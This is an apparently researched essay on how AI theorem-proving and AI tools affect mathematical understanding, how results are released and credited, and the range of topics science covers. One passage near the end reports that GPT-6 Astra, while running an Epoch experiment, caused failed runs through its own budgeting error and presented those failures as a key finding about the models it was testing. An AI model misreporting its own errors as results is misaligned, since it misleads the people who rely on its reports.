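The two objections leave open the medallists' most important prediction, that a flood of solutions "could destroy fertile ground". The medallists give several reasons. Companies announce results hastily, before anyone can isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. Advisers set problems partly to train students, and AI may solve those problems first. An idea also needs people to develop it and connect it with other ideas, and people may be unwilling to do this for an AI's results.

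In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares the second worry to the loss of browsing in libraries. He recalls that people who went to a shelf for one book often found a better one beside it. Online search gave them the book they wanted but took away the browsing. An AI that answers a question can similarly prevent the discoveries people would have made while failing to answer it. People gave up browsing anyway, and it would be difficult to show that they know less as a result.

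Thurston's essay describes a closer precedent. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, and some advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed many interesting questions remained, but his papers had been hard for outsiders to learn from, and people saw little chance of winning credit. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and a large community formed around the subject.

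This is one man's recollection, but it makes the medallists' prediction plausible. One person proving theorems faster than others could absorb them was enough to drive mathematicians out of a field that still had good questions. The recollection also suggests that the outcome depends partly on how the solver communicates, and Thurston could at least answer questions about his proofs.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, sees more opportunity in the October release. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. The Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compares this objection to the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan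 who had told him to prove all those strange identities. He still wants to keep human understanding central to mathematics and to press AI companies to behave better.

Persiflage takes a similar view of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, another number theorist, had called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash, and concludes that "the work on RH can begin" now that people have a proof to study.

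Many open problems also remain. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems it tried, though later models will probably solve more of them. People can learn from solved problems too. Gowers learned from trying the case of cubes in Fermat's Last Theorem because he did not know that Leonhard Euler had dealt with it more than 200 years earlier, and he had no answer to look up. The students in the Turkish trial could ask a chatbot for answers, and many did. For training, whether AI has solved a problem may therefore matter less than whether the student can get the solution at once.

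Nobody has yet measured whether AI has increased or reduced how much mathematicians as a group understand. The wave of results is only months old, and Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof alone will take years. The medallists have identified a plausible way for AI to do harm, but the evidence that it is already doing so is anecdotal.

### The argument that understanding has final value

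Aaronson adds that people could also let AI understand and apply new ideas for them, if they were happy to do so. This raises the question of whether human understanding matters only as a means to something else.

Suppose a machine could decide whether any mathematical statement was true, and use the answer to design bridges and medicines without ever making a mistake. Nobody would need to understand mathematics to apply it or to check the machine. Anyone who still sees a loss believes that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

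*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) comes close to this position by describing theorems and proofs as the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding as its product. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) also calls human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. But a primary goal need not be valuable for its own sake. A vaccine laboratory's main goal is to make vaccines, which people want only because they prevent disease. Several of the medallists' reasons are also instrumental, such as the dependence of science and technology on mathematical tools and the value of problems for training students.

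Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, which is better evidence that they value understanding. Carl Friedrich Gauss, for example, found eight proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers. This is hard to explain if mathematicians care only about which statements are true. But it doesn't prove that they value understanding for itself, because Gauss was also looking for a method that would extend to higher powers.

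Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and he values the discovery of truths whether or not people can understand them. A luxury can still be valuable for its own sake, as music is for many people. His point is about priorities, and it has some force when public money pays for mathematics. Taxpayers who would fund a cure for a disease may be less willing to fund a mathematician's satisfaction in knowing why a theorem holds, especially if an AI could supply the useful results.

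If understanding has final value, people should keep the time, training and opportunity to understand mathematics, but it does not follow that AI should stop proving theorems. AI research conflicts with that aim only if the mass production of results takes those opportunities away, so the argument still depends on the medallists' prediction.

### Whether AI could explain its own proofs

The medallists write that AI could enhance and accelerate mathematical understanding. Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good only at proving theorems. If it becomes equally good at explaining them, a large number of new proofs could help people understand much more mathematics than they do today.

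An AI might begin simplifying the Riemann proof by deleting the steps the argument does not need. It could then identify the few intermediate results on which everything else depends, and write an outline a specialist could read in a week. A reader who got stuck could ask for a simpler case, or ask what would go wrong without a certain assumption. Readers of difficult papers rarely get this much help, because the author may have died or be too busy to answer questions.

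The Middlebury trial offers some evidence that AI explanations help people learn established material. Explaining a new proof is harder, because there is no textbook to check the explanation against. Lean checks the formal proof, not the English account of it, so an AI could give a clear and appealing reason that is not the real one. Mathematicians could reduce this risk by having the AI also state each main step of its outline in Lean. That would confirm that the steps are true and fit together, but a person would still have to judge whether they capture the important idea.

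Readers may also overestimate how much they have understood, as the Turkish students did with their AI tutor. A mathematician could test their own understanding by studying an AI's explanation and then, without the AI, teaching the argument to colleagues who are free to interrupt. A stricter test would be to use the main idea on a problem that the AI had not discussed. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that if AI takes over much of the research, other mathematicians will still have to check, explain and understand the proofs. AI may take over much of the explaining too, but it cannot do the understanding for people.

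## Mathematicians' proposals for releasing, teaching and crediting work

The Fields medallists ended their letter by calling for urgent action from mathematicians and AI companies. Ten days later, nine mathematicians announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which advises companies on how to release the mathematics their models produce. Other mathematicians have proposed changing how their own departments train students, hire and give credit.

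### Nine unpaid advisers

In response to the medallists' letter, OpenAI asked some mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians and the company agreed on an independent group instead, and the mathematicians invited others to join. The members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They introduced the group on 21 September in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. The group will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but no company has to follow its advice.

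Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the members take no money for the work and that the institute provides their technical and legal support. Apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. He concedes that nine people are not a representative sample of mathematicians, and that companies may ignore their advice or use it for publicity. He joined anyway because he didn't see how mathematicians could refuse to advise companies and then complain about how those companies released results.

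In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi questioned the value of advising companies that could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they cared about academic standards. OpenAI did employ mathematicians. In its statement about the group, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company wrote that the pace of progress had surprised its mathematicians. It had begun training a new model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. An outside group can add public criticism, which employees are rarely free to offer.

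The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing these results. More than 600 people answered the group's request for views, and on 29 September it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group writes that a clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people who answer such requests probably have stronger views than those who don't, so this is evidence of considerable support but not of consensus.

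### One proof under the group's rules

Suppose a company's internal model proves a forty-year-old conjecture about knots, and the employee who prompted it is a software engineer who can't follow the proof.

AGMAI would first ask whether any mathematician fully understands the proof and takes responsibility for it. If a mathematician on the company's staff does, she posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal and gives talks, as mathematicians did before AI. The talks help test her understanding, because a speaker who doesn't understand the proof will have trouble with questions. If nobody understands it, as with much of the Riemann proof two months later, the company has extra duties.

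Under the group's proposal, the company has to search the literature for the ideas in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found those ideas independently. It also has to get a model to rewrite the proof as an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. The group assigns both jobs to the company because language models make them easy and because mathematicians would otherwise have to do them afterwards. A company whose models write badly must still do the best it can with them.

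The paper then goes into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. If a reader found a gap in the knot proof, a company hosting the paper on its own website could repair the proof and replace the old version without telling anyone. A repository with permanent identifiers and a record of changes would let someone who had relied on the first version see what was wrong with it. The group also wants readers to be able to comment on papers there. Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, has been building a site for this purpose. In *ProofForum* (2026), he says mathematicians could use the site to examine, correct and attribute AI-made proofs.

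The company publishes the paper with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. The prompts help readers judge how much a person contributed. An employee who typed "prove this conjecture" contributed much less than one who spent weeks suggesting approaches and rejecting bad ones.

The company should also provide a formal proof if it can, and a separate file that states the theorem, so that others can run the kind of check that the Riemann proof later passed. If a full formal proof would cause too much delay, the company should say how much of the proof it has formalized. For example, it might report that the computer has checked everything except two theorems that mathematicians already accept.

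The company must also explain how it came to use AI on this conjecture. If it releases many results at once, it must also report how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI released ten results in August, and Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that it put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but gave no number of failures. A solution cost less than $2,000 if the model tried only those ten problems, but up to $20,000 if it tried 100 and OpenAI spent the same on each. In the second case, a mathematician with a similar problem should expect about a one-in-ten chance that the model would solve it.

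Finally, the company would help pay for people to understand the proof. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) gives grants and conferences as examples. Nonprofits that already distribute research funding would decide who gets the money, rather than the company or the advisory group, so that mathematicians lead the effort to understand the result. An important or complicated proof would call for more support than a minor one.

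Parts of this procedure depend on the company's honesty. Outsiders can check a Lean proof, but when a model is private, they can't tell whether the company has left failures out of its count.

### Whether companies should test models on open problems

These rules are for companies that test private models on advanced mathematical problems, though the group asks them in the first paragraph of its recommendations to stop this testing. A knot theorist who has spent ten years on a conjecture gains little from careful citations if a model she can't use has already proved it.

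OpenAI did not agree to stop. In its 6 October statement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company argued that it needs to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to speed up development of tools for those fields. It also said it was working towards a responsible release of the model.

A company could measure much of a model's ability without using up open problems. It could ask mathematicians for theorems they have proved but not yet published, then test whether the model can prove them too. But this test would not show that a model can go beyond what people have managed, as OpenAI's results did.

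Releasing the model sooner would not have kept the problems open either, because its users would have solved many of them. But it might have led to better understanding. A mathematician who uses a public model has usually chosen the problem for a reason and wants to know why the answer is true, so someone is more likely to be able to explain the proof.

### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published its results a week after the group's recommendations. The results filled 722 manuscripts, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI said it had consulted the advisory group and drawn on its recommendations, but it followed only some of them.

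| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Used a private model and defended the practice |
| Careful citations and readable papers | Set up procedures for citations and revisions, and promised to improve both citations and exposition in future releases |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while it looked for a community-run alternative |
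| Prompts, a summary of the reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Included complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results and promised more |
| A report of failures and of how it chose the problems | Published statistics on the problems it attempted |
| Funding for human understanding, which existing nonprofits would distribute | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

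OpenAI did best at reporting failures, and outsiders know how often the model failed because it published the figures. It disclosed much less about reasoning, with ten summaries covering fewer than 3% of the 372 results. It also warned readers that some results without a formal proof might contain errors. Three weeks earlier, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) had argued in *AI and Mathematical Research* that nobody should shift the work of checking and presenting AI results onto the mathematical community without its agreement. OpenAI's warning was honest, but it left much of that work to mathematicians.

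In OpenAI's defence, the group had also asked for results as soon as possible. While the company kept its proofs private, a doctoral student could have spent months on a problem that the model had already solved. Preparing hundreds of papers properly would have delayed their release further. OpenAI could have eased the conflict by naming the solved problems at once and releasing the papers in batches as it finished checking and rewriting them.

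### The call to stop working with OpenAI

The strongest reaction came from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which mathematicians had founded in September to protect their subject from AI companies. The founding announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), requires members to promise publicly not to work for AI companies and not to publish text that an AI model wrote. Members can also promise to avoid AI in their core mathematical work. By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom did their research without AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

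The day after OpenAI's release, the association published a response on its *Statements* page (2026). It accused the company of ignoring the central premise of the advisory group's position and called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power". It also urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

The association is right that OpenAI rejected the group's first request. But calling that request the "central premise" overstates its role, because the group wrote the rest of its recommendations for companies that keep testing.

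A boycott would probably not slow the production of results, since most needed only one prompt, but it could deprive OpenAI of expert advice and the approval that comes with it. Hairer worried that refusing to talk would let the company portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. A boycott and talks may also reinforce each other, because a company has more reason to listen to a moderate group when a less patient one is recruiting.

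The promise not to publish AI-written text has a different purpose, which is to protect mathematicians' expertise. AHM argues that they develop it through writing and careful thinking, so those who delegate the writing lose some of the thinking. The trial with programmers supports this only in part, because some people who had AI write their code still learned well by working to understand it. A mathematician might also learn a good deal by studying an AI's draft closely, but the promise would still stop her from publishing it.

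### Paying people to understand the results

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation are contributing money and resources, and OpenAI has pledged $5 million (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026). Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) described the pledge as an attempt to address the backlash over AI in mathematics.

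Paying through an established foundation fits the group's recommendation, provided the foundation rather than the companies chooses the recipients. The $15 million is small compared with the number of results. If all of it went to studying OpenAI's October release, each of the 372 results would get about $40,000, less than a postdoctoral researcher in the United States earns in a year. Some results would need far less, but others could occupy several people for years.

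A researcher's salary for a month is several times the cost of the computing behind one result, even at the top of the range that Leech and colleagues estimated. Companies can therefore produce results much more cheaply than people can study them, and even a generous fund would have to leave most results unstudied. It therefore matters who chooses which ones are worth studying.

### Judging people by more than their papers

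Departments have long hired mathematicians largely on the theorems they have proved. Alfes and colleagues point out that, with AI, mathematicians can publish a correct result without understanding it. They conclude that a published result alone is no longer enough to judge someone's competence.

In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT propose that mathematicians give up an "ownership culture" in which people build careers on being first and on their lists of publications. They want hiring and graduate education to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work.

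Two job applicants might each have four good papers. One developed the arguments over several years, while the other got them from an AI and has read them twice. The papers may look equally impressive, but after an hour at a blackboard, examiners would probably know who had developed the arguments. They could ask why a proof needs a particular assumption, or have the applicant work through an example that is not in the paper. Applicants could prepare with AI but not use it in the room, just as chess players are banned from using engines during games.

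Oral examinations protect skill by giving people a reason to acquire it, but, as Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour warned, they do not provide the practice that builds it. A young mathematician who expects to be examined on explanations will practise explaining, but may never spend a year stuck on a problem.

The main burden of oral examinations on departments would be staff time. If 300 people applied for a post and three examiners spent an hour with each, the examinations would take 900 hours, or more than 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. In practice, the department would examine only a shortlist, and would probably still use papers to choose it. Oral examinations also disadvantage people who are nervous or working in a second language. A department could reduce this problem by using several kinds of evidence, since mentoring and long collaborations reveal more about a person than a single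 examination does.

AI might take over some of the other work that Etingof and Gerovitch recommend. For example, they want mathematicians to repair and formalise the existing literature, but AI already writes formal proofs on a scale that no group of people could match. They also expect mathematicians to keep deciding which questions deserve attention, though they concede that AI may eventually do this better too. But they argue that mathematics exists to expand what people know and understand, so people still have to take part. This argument will not persuade anyone who values mathematics only for its results.

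### Training doctoral students

Doctoral students encounter AI before they have acquired the skills of older mathematicians. *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), by a collective of researchers in symplectic geometry, sets out rules for both groups.

The geometers neither ban AI nor require it. A student who gets an idea, a lemma or a calculation from AI must keep the prompts and answers, for instance in a "lab notebook", disclose the help in the thesis, and fully master the result. Students cannot submit AI-written text as a thesis. At the final examination, the examiners check that the student has command of all the new results. The geometers want enough time for this check, and want students to know beforehand what the examiners expect.

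The examination is a better safeguard than the notebook, which depends on the student's honesty. A student could leave prompts out of the notebook, just as some programmers in the pilot trials ignored the instruction not to use AI. Examiners with enough time to ask about the thesis would find out if the student didn't understand it.

The geometers also advise supervisors to consider whether AI could quickly solve a problem before assigning it, just as they would check whether someone had already published the answer. This protects students from suddenly losing a thesis topic, but it could leave them without easier problems to learn on. Gowers's experience with Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that supervisors could address this by having new students work without AI on problems that AI can already solve, and saving the harder ones for the thesis. Some doctors propose a similar order for colonoscopy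 trainees.

Universities would pay for AI subscriptions and equipment, so that a student's access didn't depend on a supervisor's budget. The geometers also want students to talk regularly with supervisors, colleagues and mathematicians elsewhere, because they worry about students spending their doctoral years alone with an AI. Some students may find a chatbot easier to approach than a busy professor, so this advice will work only if professors make themselves available.

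Using a commercial model can also put a student's ideas at risk. The geometers tell students not to give such a model a collaborator's unpublished draft without permission. Alfes and colleagues compare the danger to front-running in finance, where a broker who knows about a client's order trades ahead of it. If a student types half of a new argument into a chatbot, the company that runs it could in principle use the idea in its own research and publish first. Alfes and colleagues would protect authorship by having companies keep users' research separate from their own, under rules that independent auditors can check.

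No one has tested any of the geometers' recommendations in a trial. Universities could test some of them fairly easily. For instance, they could randomly assign new doctoral students to spend their first term working on problems either with or without AI, then compare how well the two groups solve and explain unfamiliar problems a year later.

### Credit for explaining

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants universities to reward what he calls motivated explanations. These introduce a new definition only after the reader knows what problem it solves, whereas a proof usually begins with definitions. The writer may also start with an idea that turns out to be wrong, while every statement in a proof must be correct. Sanderson also wants writers to explain why the theorem is worth stating.

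Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes illustrates the difference. A textbook might tell the reader to take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of its prime factors are on the list. The proof is correct, but a reader may wonder how anyone thought of it.

A motivated explanation could start with the primes 2, 3 and 5 and look for a number that none of them divides. Their product, 30, is divisible by all three. The next number, 31, is one more than a multiple of each, so none of them divides it. This method doesn't always produce a prime, though the reader might now guess that it does. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. But neither of those primes is in the original list, and the proof needs only one new prime.

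Sanderson accepts that no computer program will ever certify an explanation the way Lean certifies a proof. He suggests asking, for each new idea, whether the reader can see where it came from. He also admits that his career gives him an obvious bias, though he has no university post that would benefit from the change.

The profession currently gives people little reason to do such work. Gowers spent about half his working time for roughly five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields. He has said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without his Fields Medal.

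Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry made a similar proposal at a Harvard meeting in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments place less value on proving a result first, particularly when AI can find the argument with little work. Departments would also count turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics as a contribution in its own right. Applicants could submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics. Mathematicians who use a theorem would cite whichever account of it helps readers most, so a good explanation could receive citations that now go to the first proof.

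Rewarding explanations would directly protect human understanding, but it would do less for people whose gift is solving problems. It would also take more of evaluators' time, because a committee can count an applicant's papers in minutes but has to read an explanation to judge it. The Harvard participants recognise that many of their proposed changes may temporarily increase the burden on staff.

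AI may soon do much of this work too. The advisory group already asks companies to have their models write readable papers with friendly introductions. The more closely companies follow that advice, the less of the work that Harvard wants to reward will remain for people. Sanderson's standard doesn't exclude AI either, since a motivated explanation need not describe how anyone actually found the idea. AI may improve more slowly at explanations than at proofs, because a computer can mark a model's proofs during training but there is no automatic test for explanations. But companies can also train models on readers' judgements.

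Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) to subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The author would get credit for what was left, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or inventing a concept.

Guo's remainder shrinks each time AI improves. Suppose a student's thesis contains a new definition and five lemmas, and AI can reproduce three of the lemmas in the year she submits it. A year later, a new model can reproduce all five. An employer who assessed her thesis then would credit her only for the definition, even though she did the same work and learned just as much.

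The Harvard participants, by contrast, would value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI has produced overlapping work. Guo's rule is a reasonable way to measure what a paper adds to a field that has AI, but a department choosing a colleague also needs to know what the author can do, which the rule measures poorly.

### Room for work without AI

The Harvard participants also want mathematicians to keep opportunities to contribute without using AI. Alfes and colleagues add that researchers should not be disadvantaged merely for declining to use particular AI systems. Etingof and Gerovitch, who are enthusiastic about AI, say they respect colleagues who abstain.

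This proposal still makes sense if an AI can do the same work, just as chess tournaments still make sense when chess engines exist. But a researcher who works without AI will publish less than colleagues who use it, and will struggle to get a job while hiring committees still count papers. This safeguard therefore depends on the reforms to hiring. Departments would also have to trust people who said they had worked without AI.

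Etingof and Gerovitch give some reasons to expect society to keep paying human mathematicians. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of academic mathematics posts, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. Governments and donors supported pure mathematics long before AI, often without expecting practical results. Students also kept going to lectures after excellent ones became available free online. These reasons are more reassuring for professors with permanent posts than for the doctoral students and postdocs who, as Alfes and colleagues note, bear many of the immediate risks.

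## Natural science and the range of questions people study

Mathematicians mostly worry about what happens once AI has solved a problem. In natural science, AI may also change which problems people choose to study. AI methods need data, and some subjects have far more of it than others. If using AI helps scientists' careers, more of them may move to data-rich subjects, leaving fewer to study the rest.

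### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, drawing on 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where most work on AI methods appears.

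The researchers trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI. They started with papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences, mixed with a random sample of other papers. They then used the model to find more journals that mainly publish AI work, and trained it again on the larger set. To check the model, they had twelve experts label 1,320 papers, with three experts judging each paper. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against these labels, on a measure that combines the share of AI papers it found with the share of its picks that were right. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

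Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not. But each AI project had fewer places for junior scientists to learn. AI projects had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other projects, while the number of established scientists differed less, at 3.58 compared with 4.01.

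Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Within each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers.

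Hao and colleagues also measured engagement, meaning how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. Ten papers that cite the same study form 45 pairs, so if citations linked nine of those pairs, engagement would be 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing AI papers, which would leave about seven linked pairs in this example. They call the resulting groups "lonely crowds" because many people work on topics close to a popular result without building on each other's work.

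AI can help individual scientists publish more while science as a whole covers fewer topics. Suppose ten scientists each study a different topic and publish one paper a year. Three of the topics have large public datasets, and on those topics AI lets a scientist publish three papers a year. The three scientists studying them adopt AI, and four others switch to those topics and do the same. The seven AI users now publish 21 papers a year and the remaining three scientists publish one each, so total output rises from 10 papers to 24, but the number of topics studied falls from ten to six. Anyone who returned to an abandoned topic would publish two fewer papers a year, so nobody has a career reason to return, even if all ten would prefer that science cover every topic.

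### Other explanations for the narrowing

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused these differences. Their comparison of careers counts anyone who has published even one paper using AI as an AI user, so prolific scientists are more likely to be counted. If each paper had a 5% chance of using AI, someone with 30 papers would have a 79% chance of counting as an AI user, while someone with three papers would have a 14% chance. When the researchers compared people with similar early careers, AI users still had more papers and citations. That makes the result more convincing, but ambition or a well-equipped laboratory could still explain part of the difference.

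The 4.63% narrowing comes from comparing AI papers with other papers from the same fields, so it does not show that science as a whole covers less than it used to. Papers that share any method will probably cover a narrower range than a random sample. This might be true of papers that used electron microscopes, but few people would conclude that microscopes had narrowed science. The measure also depends on a single outlying paper in each batch, though a second measure, of how evenly papers are spread across topics, also indicated narrowing.

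Most of the data predate current language models. The most common methods in the study were older techniques for classifying data and recognising images. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers published since 2023, but call that analysis preliminary.

James Evans, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, has since studied language models directly in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026). In it, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning kept producing similar ideas. Reasoning models produced a wider range, but no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect. Evans also analysed 39 million papers and found that null claims became much rarer and the range of ideas shrank after ChatGPT's release. This analysis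 tracks change over time, which the *Nature* study did not, but other changes after 2022 could also explain the results.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Laboratories kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate. Drug developers had not yet shifted toward the less-studied proteins as basic researchers had.

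The two results are compatible. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data strongly influenced where scientists used AI, and AlphaFold supplied data about proteins for which little had existed. AI may therefore narrow research when it only analyses existing data, and widen research when it produces reliable information about neglected subjects.

### Three illusions of understanding

Scientists might not notice if their questions narrowed. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do, and describe three such illusions. Suppose that Ilse, the soil microbiologist, wants to know why some farmland is losing carbon.

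Ilse trains a model that uses the bacteria in a soil sample to predict whether a field is losing carbon. The model is right 97% of the time, so she concludes that certain bacteria cause the loss. But drainage may be the cause, and the bacteria may thrive in drained soil. Ilse has mistaken a good prediction for an explanation, which Messeri and Crockett call the illusion of explanatory depth.

Next, an AI agent tests 10,000 hypotheses about which bacterial genes matter. Every hypothesis concerns bacteria, because those are in the database, and nobody has asked about earthworms or ploughing. The search still looks exhaustive, which is the illusion of exploratory breadth. Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from social science, where online studies made questionnaires more common and observations of behaviour less common, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

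Finally, Ilse's colleagues disagree about which soils are healthy, so they let an AI grade them. The model learned from agronomists' grades of European wheat fields, and it marks down a productive rice paddy. In an example of the illusion of objectivity, the laboratory treats the grades as neutral, though they reflect one group's idea of good soil.

The first illusion has the most evidence. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, as did students who used AI to answer test questions. Messeri and Crockett base their case for the other two illusions on the history and sociology of science, and don't measure how often researchers who use AI have them.

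People were prone to all three before AI. Messeri and Crockett describe how scientists from similar backgrounds once mistook their shared outlook for an unbiased one. Evans also found that scientists favour ideas that resemble their own and care more about whether an idea is likely to be true than whether it is new. An AI that suggested unfamiliar hypotheses might therefore broaden a laboratory's thinking. The danger specific to AI is that thousands of laboratories may rely on the same few tools and so overlook the same things.

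Better models could also dispel some illusions. If Ilse asked a current AI what else might explain her result, it would probably mention drainage, but she would have to think to ask. Messeri and Crockett anticipated more capable tools and warned that scientists may trust them more and question them less.

Messeri and Crockett don't want scientists to give up AI. They recommend working in teams whose members have varied backgrounds. They consider the risk low when scientists use AI for work they could do themselves, such as writing familiar code. Ilse's use of AI for statistics no longer meets that condition, because she has lost the skill to do the work herself.

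### What scientists still contribute

It is no longer safe to assume that calculation will need human scientists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

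Most of the problems required the agent to adapt a known method. One was to calculate, in four dimensions, a quantity that an earlier paper had worked out for a five-dimensional spacetime. Two weaker agents copied the five-dimensional formulas, while GPT-6 Astra adapted them correctly. The one problem it missed required working backward from a given curve to an equation that would produce it.

Before such a calculation can be done, someone has to choose a theory, ask a question about it and turn the question into something with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues think agents are much worse at these earlier steps. A good physicist who finds a problem too hard looks for an easier one that is still interesting, but agents rarely do this. When asked to propose problems, they dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers say they cannot quantify these impressions, which come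 from their own work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure such weaknesses by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

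Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met its employee standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These tasks concern AI and its economics, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the models would perform in a biology laboratory.

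A larger experiment also found more rigour than originality. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories let 936 agents run studies and review one another's work for twelve weeks. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was rigorous but that they still needed human guidance. Most of the experiments were on small language models, which the agents could test by running code, whereas an ecologist may have to wait a year for the next measurement.

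AI agents may fail to pursue their good ideas. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents proposed some directions that impressed expert reviewers. The agents soon dropped these based on poor or synthetic data, then stuck with less promising ones despite bad feedback. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement.

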